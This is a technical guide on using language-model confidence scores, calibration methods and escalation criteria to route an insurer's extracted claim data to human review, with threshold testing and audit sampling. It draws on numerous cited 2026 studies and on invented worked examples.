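Let w be the share of outputs that get a particular score s, a the share of those that are correct, and A the share correct overall. Then:

- reliability = Σ w(s − a)², the calibration error in squared form
- resolution = Σ w(a − A)², which measures how far the score separates outputs into groups with different error rates
- uncertainty = A(1 − A), which depends only on how often the model is right

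For the insurer, uncertainty is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384. The constant score's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is also 0.0384. The informative score has a resolution of 0.2 × (0.87 − 0.96)² + 0.8 × (0.9825 − 0.96)² = 0.0020, which lowers its Brier score to 0.0364. The badly scaled version has the same resolution, but its reliability term of 0.0112 raises its Brier score to 0.0476, so by Brier score alone it looks worse than the constant score, which carries no information.

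*Platt scaling* repairs this kind of fault. It replaces each score p with

σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), σ is the function that reverses it, and an analyst chooses a and b to fit a set of checked outputs. With a = 1.58 and b = 0.57, the score of 0.70 becomes 0.87 and the score of 0.90 becomes 0.98. The reliability term drops to almost nothing, and a threshold of 0.967 now sends the right 2,000 letters to staff.

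Rescaling the constant score would not help, because letters with the same score before rescaling have the same score afterwards. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves the general result. If a rescaling g always turns a higher score into a higher score, then g(p) is at least some threshold t exactly when p is at least the score that g turns into t. Any group of outputs that can pass after rescaling could therefore have passed before it, at a different threshold. The trade-off between coverage (the share of outputs that pass without review) and errors doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC.

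The result applies when all outputs share a single curve. Separate curves for typed and handwritten letters could change the order, as separate thresholds would, but any improvement would come from knowing which letters are handwritten, not from the rescaling itself.

Temperature scaling, a common alternative to Platt scaling, has no offset b, so it can't move a score from above one half to below it. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-1B stated high confidence on a set of science questions but got only about a quarter of them right. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression, a third rescaling method, fits a step function and can merge neighbouring scores. In Shen's tests it turned an average of 20 distinct scores into about 5, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold.

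A vendor's report of a low calibration error is little evidence that its score can select outputs for review. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and a score from the model's internal states. The three scores had calibration errors of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, respectively, which were too close to separate statistically, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The calibration comparison is less exact because each score's error was measured on a somewhat different set of questions.

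In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), rescaling four models' stated confidence with isotonic regression cut its calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. But rescaling can't close the gap in AUROC, which was between 0.53 and 0.60 for stated confidence before rescaling and between 0.63 and 0.75 for the study's main confidence measure.

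### A comparison of scores on one small model

Alves and Vermeersch compared most of these scores on the same task. They used gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with 2 billion parameters, to answer questions from two public datasets. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, which is fairly close to finding a policy number in a letter. Software graded each answer against reference answers and marked 81% of the 10,705 in the validation set correct.

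Their main proposal is a trained head, a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that uses the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer. They trained it on answers to questions outside the validation set. They also trained three classifiers that use only the text of the passage, question and answer. They compared these with token probability, stated confidence, a judge (the same 2B model in a separate call) and Laya, a small open model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. They left out agreement among samples because of the computation it requires.

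For each score, they found the threshold at which 95% of the passed answers were correct, and measured what share of all answers passed. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of the insurer's 400 errors would be among the 2,000 lowest-scoring letters if the score had the same AUROC there. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong letters follow bell curves of equal width.

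| Score | AUROC | Share automated at 95% accuracy | The same on unfamiliar datasets | Errors in the insurer's 2,000 lowest-scoring letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% | about 305 |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% | about 245 |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% | about 245 |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.0% | about 205 |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% | about 190 |
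| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 110 |

At the 95% target, the trained head left 38% of the answers for a person to review, and 43% of those were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Token probability and the text classifiers had the same AUROC as each other. At a 90% target, they came fairly close to the head, automating 72% to 75% of the answers compared with the head's 85.5%. They fell far behind at 95% because a strict target depends only on the highest-scoring answers, and too many of theirs were wrong. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over the whole ranking.

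Before any rescaling, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the trained head (0.07 against 0.22), but the head was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a resolution of 0.064 against 0.012. The model stated only 8 distinct confidence values across all the answers, mostly near its overall accuracy. The head's Brier score was 0.16, the same as a constant score would have had, because its poor calibration cancelled out the benefit of its higher resolution. Platt scaling then reduced the head's calibration error to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the best of any method, while the Brier score for stated confidence stayed at 0.15.

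The token probabilities worked well only when averaged over the answer itself. The model wrote its answers in a structured format with a longer explanation attached, and when Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the whole output, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. An insurer that extracts several fields per letter should therefore compute a score for each field.

The figure of zero for stated confidence makes the weaker scores look worse than they are for a team with a fixed number of reviews. The insurer needs a score to choose 2,000 letters, and even a modest ranking helps with that. It doesn't need one to reach 95% accuracy, because its model is already right 96% of the time. On the conversion in the table, reviewers would see about 190 errors if the judge's scores were used to choose the letters, more than twice as many as with random selection. With stated confidence they would see about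 110, hardly more than the 100 that the insurer finds by reviewing its longest letters. The 260 errors in the insurer's example correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.82.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar material. Alves and Vermeersch applied the trained head, without retraining it, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical questions and school textbooks. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 across the six, still the highest of any method. But at its original threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the passed answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a threshold chosen on the new data, the head could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy. Part of the reason is that the model got only 65% of these questions right, but the study can't separate this effect from that of the weaker ranking. A new claim form or line of business could have a similar effect for the insurer, so it would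 need to check the score again after such a change.

These figures may not apply directly to other systems, because the study covers one small model and 98.5% of the validation answers come from one dataset. On the 164 answers from the other dataset, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the judge did slightly better than the trained head, though the difference could easily be chance. A larger model would probably be a better judge. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study. Their code isn't public.

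The head also had about 22,000 errors to learn from, because about a quarter of its 88,086 training answers were wrong. The insurer's model makes 400 errors a month, and staff would have to check every letter to find them all.

Li (2026) gives some evidence that a score trained for one document task can work with less training data. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, a 4-billion-parameter model uses reports of medical trials to classify whether an outcome increased, decreased or didn't change significantly. Li trained it on 5,279 examples, with a classification head that gives a probability for each of the three answers. Li registered the criteria for success before the test. On 1,218 test questions, the model's calibration error was 0.017. Overall, 7.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident in.

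These figures imply that the least confident fifth of Li's answers had an error rate of about 26% and contained roughly 70% of all the errors. The insurer's lowest-scoring fifth contains 65% of its errors, so the example assumes a score that is good but has precedent. However, Li's model had only three possible answers, while a policy number can take millions of values. Li's test articles also came from the same collection as the training articles.

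### Whether larger models know when they are wrong

The confidence that small models state is consistently poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none had an AUROC above 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence gave almost no sign of which answers were wrong. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt asks only for a percentage. In Shen's tests, typical stated confidence hardly changed with model size. Larger models looked better calibrated mainly because their higher accuracy was closer to the confidence that all the models stated.

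Larger commercial models can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, behind older models from the same company.

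The study uses the Brier score to measure calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have had a Brier score of about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.040 lower, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105. A constant confidence would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right.

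Results on these questions may overstate how well the models' confidence ranks answers, because a model can often recognize an unknowable question, and lowering its confidence on all of them already improves the ranking. That would not help with the insurer's letters, which are all of one kind. Questions about tables are closer to the insurer's task, and results on them differ sharply between models. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), most models' stated confidence averaged between 95% and 99%, and only one of five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, told right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. Its AUROC dropped to 0.507 when the researchers asked it in a second step whether its answer was true, even though the same step helped other models. Cacioli had earlier found three response patterns among 20 leading models, and according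 to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), two of these patterns give no information about which individual answers are right. The paper sets out a method for detecting this before anyone relies on a model's confidence.

Findings also differ on whether agreement among samples works better than stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that agreement had more resolution. But Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models that reason at length before they answer, on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities, and found that agreement discriminated less well than stated confidence when the number of samples was moderate. Most of the improvement came from combining the two, and two samples were enough to get much of it.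 For an organisation that can't see inside its model, this combination seems sensible to try first.

Software engineering is a harder case. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

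| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after inspection | AUROC after inspection | AUROC before any code was written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The agents did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, after seeing the finished code than when they had only the task and the existing program. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the agent inspecting it more confident. With 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide, and the 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70.

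Telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, and the AUROC rose to 0.64 and 0.57, though neither gain was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount on both. Platt scaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than with the bug-hunting prompt, but the AUROC was still only 0.58. A review rule based on the rescaled score could therefore miss most of the failures, even though the score is almost perfectly calibrated.

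A small test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar result. Confidence helped tell right answers from wrong ones on structured question answering but was of little use on a set of software engineering tasks. The test covered only two model families and four benchmarks, so the contrast between kinds of task is more credible than the exact figures. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that failures on the same software tasks are hard to foresee and mostly silent, meaning that nothing visible goes wrong. The paper's own method, which estimates confidence from past experience, brought only a modest improvement on those tasks.

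Agents on other long tasks are overconfident too. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.1 had calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66 on five benchmarks. One way to score a whole run is to multiply the agent's confidence at each step, but this gives longer runs lower scores whatever the agent reports. When the researchers replaced the reported confidences with random numbers, the products still helped to identify failed runs on some benchmarks. Such a score can therefore act as a complexity rule, and comparing it with the number of steps would reveal this.

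Even a confidence score that found every error would help only where a person can do better than the model. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* combined human and AI answers to 1,886 questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions. People were right on another 8.9% that the AI got wrong, so perfect routing could have reached about 78%, but routing by confidence reached only 69.3%.

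Because results vary so much by model and task, the insurer should test candidate scores on its own letters before it pays for one. It can take letters whose correct data it knows, compute each score, and count how many errors fall among the lowest-scoring fifth. The precision of this test depends more on the number of errors than on the number of letters. A sample of 1,000 letters contains about 40 errors, which would give an AUROC of 0.80 a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. That is enough to reject a score that does no better than chance, and usually enough to separate the trained head from the judge if they differ as much as they did for Alves and Vermeersch, but not enough to choose between scores as close as the judge and Laya.

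## Turning score patterns into escalation criteria

After the insurer chooses a score, its staff still need to know what a low value means and how to respond. A few score patterns are common enough to write rules for, though each can mislead.

### What the patterns suggest

A letter can have a high average score even when one field is doubtful. Suppose 19 of a letter's 20 fields score 0.99 and the other scores 0.55. The average is 0.968, just above the insurer's break-even threshold of 0.967, so the letter would pass with a value that is almost as likely to be wrong as right. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports a test in which five models extracted data from insurance claims written for the test. The models got 75% to 78% of the fields right, but only 30% to 40% of the claims had no wrong field.

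The simplest response is to use the lowest field score as the trigger and send the clerk that field instead of the whole letter. Goh and Mueller, who work for the software company Cleanlab, use a harmonic mean, which low values pull down more than an ordinary average. It drops sharply when a score is near zero, but the 20-field record would still get 0.95. However, the lowest score tends to fall as the number of fields grows. If 2% of correct fields score low by chance, about 10% of five-field letters contain at least one, compared with 33% of 20-field letters. To avoid escalating letters just because they have many fields, the insurer can count only the fields that affect a payment or a decision.

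A narrow margin between the probabilities of the most likely answer (p₁) and the second most likely (p₂) suggests that two readings are competing. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this margin, p₁ − p₂, on content moderation and found that it ranked errors almost exactly as well as p₁ alone. This is unsurprising, because with only two possible answers the margin is 2p₁ − 1. The margin is mainly useful for showing the reviewer which two answers to compare.

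The margin can be narrow for harmless reasons, such as two ways of writing the same date. Giving the model a fixed list of options avoids this. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) used this method in an assistant for sales quotes, and the option probabilities had a calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for the same model's verbal confidence estimates.

The way samples disagree can show a reviewer what to check. If they split between $1,200 and $7,200, a clerk should look at the digit. If some contain a value and others leave the field empty, the letter may not contain that information. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, makes disagreement more informative by using two prompts on each document, one for the value of each field and one for whatever values stand out. The first pushes the model to supply a value even when the document has none. The second misses inconspicuous fields but produces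 fewer invented values, so a value that appears only with the first prompt is suspect.

Kumar combined this comparison with token probabilities and measures of how readable the scan was. On 267 invoice fields, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for agreement among five ordinary samples and 0.71 for average token probability. Readability measures alone reached 0.90, probably because a model can copy a smudged character with high confidence. The test was small, used one model, and comes from a company that processes documents. Kumar's headline result of 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields with the highest scores is also impossible as described, because about 27% of all fields were wrong and even a perfect ranking couldn't exceed 92%.

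Disagreement between samples is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of a correct answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these mistakes *self-consistent errors*. More samples won't expose them, but a different prompt, another model or the claim file might.

Scores that bunch on a few values limit where a team can put its threshold. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only 15 to 28 different values, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions. If the insurer's model gave 100 as often, 6,840 letters would tie at that score. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that outputs with the same score pass or go to review together. If another 1,900 letters tied at 95, a threshold could therefore send 1,260 or 3,160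 letters to review, but not 2,000.

The insurer could break the tie at random or with a second score, such as token probability. A finer score would also help. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a trained readout gave 372 usable thresholds on mathematics questions, while two methods based on stated confidence gave 15 and 22.

Scores that bunch at a few values may still separate good outputs from bad ones, but bunching can distort a test of the score. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes a test that split each model's scores at the median. When scores tied at the median counted as high, 31 of 33 models passed, and when they counted as low, 28 failed. The paper recommends testing a score at the threshold that the organisation will use.

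The last pattern is a shift in the whole distribution. Normally 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 letters score below 0.967. If 3,000 did one month, either the letters or the system would have changed. To find out which, the insurer can rerun a few hundred saved letters from earlier months. If their scores have changed, the cause is the model, the prompt or the scoring method. If they haven't, the new letters are different, perhaps because a storm has brought in more handwritten ones.

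An insurer that always reviews the 2,000 lowest-scoring letters could miss a shift in scores, because its queue never changes size. It should also record the highest score in that queue. A shift doesn't show whether accuracy has changed, and accuracy can fall while scores stay the same, so someone has to check actual outputs.

When Kumar's score was trained on invoices and applied to a new document type, shop receipts, it ranked errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.86, and its calibration error was 0.24. Rescaling on receipts with known answers cut the calibration error to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 checked fields are enough for this rescaling, but the cross-validation described in the paper would normally use about 660 for each fit.

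### One claim letter, field by field

The following letter is invented. A claimant writes that water came up through a blocked drain during a storm and damaged the basement.

| Field | Model's value | What the scores show | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy number | A number in the insurer's records | 0.99, and both prompts give the same number | Let it pass |
| Accident date | 3 April 2026 | 0.98, and all ten samples agree, but the letter has 03/04/2026 | A clerk checks the claim file |
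| Amount claimed | $1,200 | 0.55, with $7,200 at 0.43, and the samples split six to four | A clerk compares both values with the page |
| Cause of damage | Flood | 0.60, with "escape of water" at 0.38 | The person responsible for the claims guidelines decides |
| Phone number | A plausible number | 0.97, but only the field-by-field prompt gives one | Delete the value, since no payment depends on it |

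The average score of 0.82 would send this letter to a clerk, who would still have to work out where the problems were. No score would reveal the problem with the date, so catching it requires a trigger based on the input, such as "both the day and the month could be 12 or less, and nothing else in the letter settles the order". The phone number needs no reviewer, because software can delete it.

### Missing evidence and unclear rules

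The amount and the cause of damage both have low scores and a close second answer, but a clerk can resolve only the amount. Although the letter describes the cause well enough, there is no guideline on whether water from a blocked drain counts as a flood.

One way to tell the two situations apart is to imagine two experienced claims handlers who both have the complete file. If they would agree, the model lacked evidence or misread it, and the letter should go to someone who can find the evidence. If they would still disagree, the guideline is unclear, and someone with the authority to change it should settle the question once. Sending such letters to whichever clerk is free would make decisions inconsistent, and similar letters would keep arriving.

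Bachar and colleagues built this distinction into a moderation system. A language model decides whether a post or video contains, for example, hate speech or violence. It answers "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" (for problems such as a missing transcript or an ambiguous video frame), or "inconclusive definition" (for gaps and conflicts in the moderation policy). Evidence problems go to senior reviewers, while definition problems lead to a change in the policy or new training examples.

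A separate classifier then predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities of the possible labels, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose one of the inconclusive labels. Bachar and colleagues trained it on answers they knew to be right or wrong, and used separate data to set the escalation threshold to minimise cost. They left out step-by-step reasoning because it made the model more confident and less well calibrated.

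The tests covered nine models, none of them at today's frontier. All nine were tested on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven were also tested on 1,680 English texts. The table compares the classifier with single scores computed from the label probabilities. The AUROC comparison uses the single score that ranked errors best, and the escalation and cost comparisons use the one with the lowest reported cost.

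| Model and test | AUROC, single score | AUROC, classifier | Escalations, single score | Escalations, classifier | Reported cost, single score | Reported cost, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text | 0.84 | 0.93 | 331 | 148 | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o, text | 0.90 | 0.91 | 275 | 151 | $74 | $51 |
| GPT-4o mini, video | 0.84 | 0.89 | 107 | 80 | $37 | $22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 0.75 | 0.68 | 90 | 20 | $51 | $40 |

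The classifier clearly helped with GPT-4o mini. On video, it ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors less well than a single score did, and it produced no savings for two Qwen models or a Llama model.

The dollar figures overstate the savings. The study sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that of an error, and 150 errors cost $127, so 148 reviews should cost about $80. The reported total of $38 is lower because the formula leaves each caught error out of the losses and also subtracts its value from the cost. The published figures imply that the reviews and missed errors alone would cost about $123 for GPT-4o mini on text, compared with $127 for never escalating and about $219 for using the single score. For the other six models in the text test, escalation would have cost about as much as never escalating, or more.

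Most of this comes from the high cost of reviews. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalating is worthwhile only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. The insurer's reviews cost 2% as much as an error, so it would gain much more from a better ranking.

Removing the inconclusive labels from the classifier's inputs raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini Flash-Lite models. This suggests the labels help predict errors. Bachar and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the right label, or whether any policy changes followed. A model could label the guideline as the problem when it has overlooked a page, so reviewers should be able to correct the label.

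### Whether the model should decide when to escalate

If a model can mark a case as inconclusive, an organisation could also let it choose when to escalate. The model would then apply its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models and found implicit thresholds from about 53% to over 100%. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies and defined the threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate. By that line, a model with a threshold over 100% would usually escalate even if its predictions were always right. The smaller Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%, so switching to a larger model in the same family could abruptly change the review workload.

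The models were also overconfident in about two-thirds of cases, but overconfidence was a poor guide to their escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident and still escalated often. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. Checking only the average would not have shown that its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

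Stating the penalties for errors and escalations helped Qwen3.5-9B mainly when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini gained most from having both, but stating the penalties alone helped it too. The figures below are the share of escalation decisions that were correct when the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
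| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B got close to 100% of decisions right when it was given an accuracy figure, but averaged about 84% without one. The figures it made up instead were usually between 75% and 85%. These caused few errors at extreme cost ratios, where the right choice is obvious. But at a ratio of four, where the choice depends more on accuracy, it got only 48% to 68% of decisions right.

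In practice, a model rarely has a reliable accuracy figure for an individual case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. When an agent can hand work to a stronger model, the calibration of its own estimate limits how much avoidable loss it causes, and confident mistakes do the most damage.

It therefore seems best to let a model add cases to the review queue but not remove any. Liu and Du's sales assistant works roughly this way. Software sends every quote that breaks a pricing rule to a manager, and the model can escalate others. In a simulation, the rules alone would have missed 49 risky decisions. The model escalated 11 of these, and the system left 23 to the salesperson because its confidence was low, but it missed the other 15. It also unnecessarily escalated 90 of the 869 decisions that broke no rule, so an organisation should count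 a model's escalations against its review capacity.

### Ordering a limited queue

More letters may meet the criteria than staff can review. Staff can start with the lowest scores, but many errors may remain in the letters they don't reach. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the least confident fifth of cases contained only half of all the errors, even with the paper's own method.

The chance of an error also isn't the only thing that makes a review worthwhile. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each answer by

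review value = (r × a × h) / q

where r is the chance that the answer is wrong, a is how readily a reviewer could fix the error, h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review. If a is the catch rate for that kind of error and h is the loss in dollars, this is the expected loss that each dollar of review prevents. Three invented letters show how it changes the order.

| Letter | Chance of error | Catch rate | Loss from an error | Cost of review | Loss prevented per dollar |
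|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged amount, no other record of it | 30% | 10% | $200 | $4 | $1.50 |
| Unclear amount, with an invoice attached | 10% | 90% | $200 | $4 | $4.50 |
| Long letter about a large claim | 2% | 60% | $5,000 | $8 | $7.50 |

The smudged letter ranks first by chance of error but last by review value. It still shouldn't simply pass. An automatic request for a clearer copy would take less effort than a review and help more.

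Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers they built from public data on company finances and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained one of five kinds of error, such as a changed number or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. With capacity for 144 reviews, sorting by risk and sorting by review value both found about as many wrong answers as possible. But sorting by risk selected about 43 errors that the available evidence could fix, while sorting by review value selected about 102. After these fixes, 88% of all errors remained when answers were sorted by risk, compared with 72% when they were sorted by review value.

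However, the new order left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The severity-weighted share of errors outside the queue rose from 55% to 67%. In one run, the queue missed only 7% of changed numbers but 62.5% of unsupported conclusions, the error type with the highest harm rating. It also missed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. With a similar order, the insurer's clerks could correct many misread amounts but let through claims under the wrong type of cover.

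The results also depend on values that the researchers chose. They rated how fixable each kind of error was, and their rules for counting a repair gave similar answers, so some of the advantage was built in. The advantage disappeared when they raised the assumptions behind those ratings by 0.2. No human reviewers took part, and the repair measure doesn't count the benefit of holding back an answer that nobody can correct, even though holding a doubtful payment is often the most useful thing a claims clerk can do. The insurer should therefore estimate catch rates from its own reviews and reserve some review capacity for the errors that would do the most harm.

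### Sample criteria for the insurer

Liu and Du's simulation illustrates how written criteria can divide work. Fixed rules sent 42.5% of decisions to a manager, the system settled 38.0% automatically, and the remaining 19.5% went to the salesperson. The insurer could follow the same order, applying its mandatory review rules first and then using scores.

1. A claims handler approves every proposed refusal and every payment over $20,000 before it takes effect. No score exempts a letter. These reviews are in addition to the 2,000 a month for extraction errors.
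2. A clerk checks any field that affects a payment if its calibrated score is below 0.967. The clerk sees the page and the two most probable values, and can hold the payment.
3. A clerk checks the claim file for any accident date whose day and month could be swapped, whatever its score.
4. If only the field-by-field prompt finds a value, software deletes it from optional fields and sends any other field to a clerk.
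5. The model can add a letter to the queue as "missing evidence" or "unclear rule". It can't remove one, and the reviewer can change the label.
6. For missing evidence, a clerk searches the claim file or asks the claimant. For an unclear rule, the person responsible for the claims guidelines decides the case and, if a similar one has come up before, amends the guideline within a month.
7. If more than 2,000 letters a month meet criteria 2 to 5, staff review them in order of expected loss prevented per dollar and draw lots for ties. They reserve 200 of the 2,000 reviews for the letters with the most money at stake, even if the errors would be hard to fix.
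8. If fewer than 17% or more than 23% of a week's letters score below 0.967, the claims manager reruns the stored letters and has staff check a random sample of new ones. Nobody changes the threshold until both results are in.

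## Setting the threshold and auditing what passes it

The insurer's break-even threshold of 0.967 is right only if the scores are calibrated. Before relying on it, the insurer should test it on letters whose correct data is known and count the errors that get through. The insurer then has to keep counting, because reviewers never see the letters that pass.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it

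The quantity to measure is the *passed-error rate*, the share of unreviewed outputs that are wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of all recent letters, including those that would pass, and establish the correct data for each one.
2. Split the sample at random into two halves and put one half aside.
3. In the other half, work out the coverage and the passed-error rate at each possible threshold.
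4. Choose a threshold and freeze it, together with the model, the prompt, the scoring method and the target.
5. Apply the frozen threshold to the half that was put aside, and adopt it only if the result meets the target.

Most of the work is in the first step. If clerks label the letters by checking the model's output, they will miss 40% of the errors, and an error rate of 4% will look like 2.4%. It is safer for two people to type the fields from the page without seeing the model's values, and for a third to use the claim file to settle any differences between them. The model's readings of letters from the same claimant also tend to be right or wrong together, so those letters belong in the same half.

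Over a full month, the insurer's letters (again with invented numbers) would give these results:

| Threshold | Letters that pass | Errors among them | Passed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 9,600 | 270 | 2.8% |
| 0.93 | 8,900 | 190 | 2.1% |
| 0.967 | 8,000 | 140 | 1.75% |
| 0.98 | 4,500 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |

A plot of the last column against the second shows the benefit of each extra review. Raising the threshold from 0.967 to 0.98 would cost $14,000 in reviews and catch 54 more errors, worth $10,800. Lowering it to 0.93 would save $3,600 in reviews but miss 30 errors that reviewers would have caught, worth $6,000. Of these three thresholds, 0.967 therefore has the lowest overall cost.

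Some organisations start from a target instead, such as a passed-error rate of 2%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum amount of review such a target requires. If a share μ of outputs is wrong and the target is α, people have to review at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs, however good the score is. For the insurer this is 0.02/0.98, or 204 letters a month. With its actual score, the insurer would need to send about 1,400 for review, and only a score that ranks the letters better could narrow that gap.

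### Why the test needs different letters

Suppose the passed-error rate in the first half is 1.9% at a threshold of 0.95, but 2.1% at both 0.94 and 0.96. The lower rate at 0.95 is probably luck, because a couple of errors happened to score just below it. A team looking for the lowest threshold that meets a 2% target would pick 0.95 because of that luck, and the rate would go up on new letters.

Alves and Vermeersch measured this effect by choosing thresholds on nine-tenths of their answers and testing them on the remaining tenth, ten times. One of their text classifiers, with a threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers, so it made nearly twice as many errors as intended. Their trained head still met its targets, probably because its threshold was based on about 4,100 top-scoring answers, compared with only about 300 for the classifier.

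The second half stops being a fair test once a team uses it to adjust the threshold. If the threshold fails, the team needs newly labelled letters to test the next one.

### What a sample can show

If the passed-error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen passed letters is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 2% and 149 letters, that chance is 4.9%. Someone who finds no errors in 149 letters can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, because at a rate of 2% or higher, more than 95% of such samples would contain an error.

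The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. If n letters contain no errors, that supports an error rate below about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 letters.

But most samples contain some errors. The insurer's true error rate of 1.75% is below 2%, but the insurer would find no errors in a sample of 149 letters only about 7% of the time. When a sample contains errors, the *Clopper-Pearson bound* gives the highest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer.

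| Passed letters checked | Errors found | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 800 | 14 | 1.75% | 2.7% |
| 2,400 | 42 | 1.75% | 2.3% |

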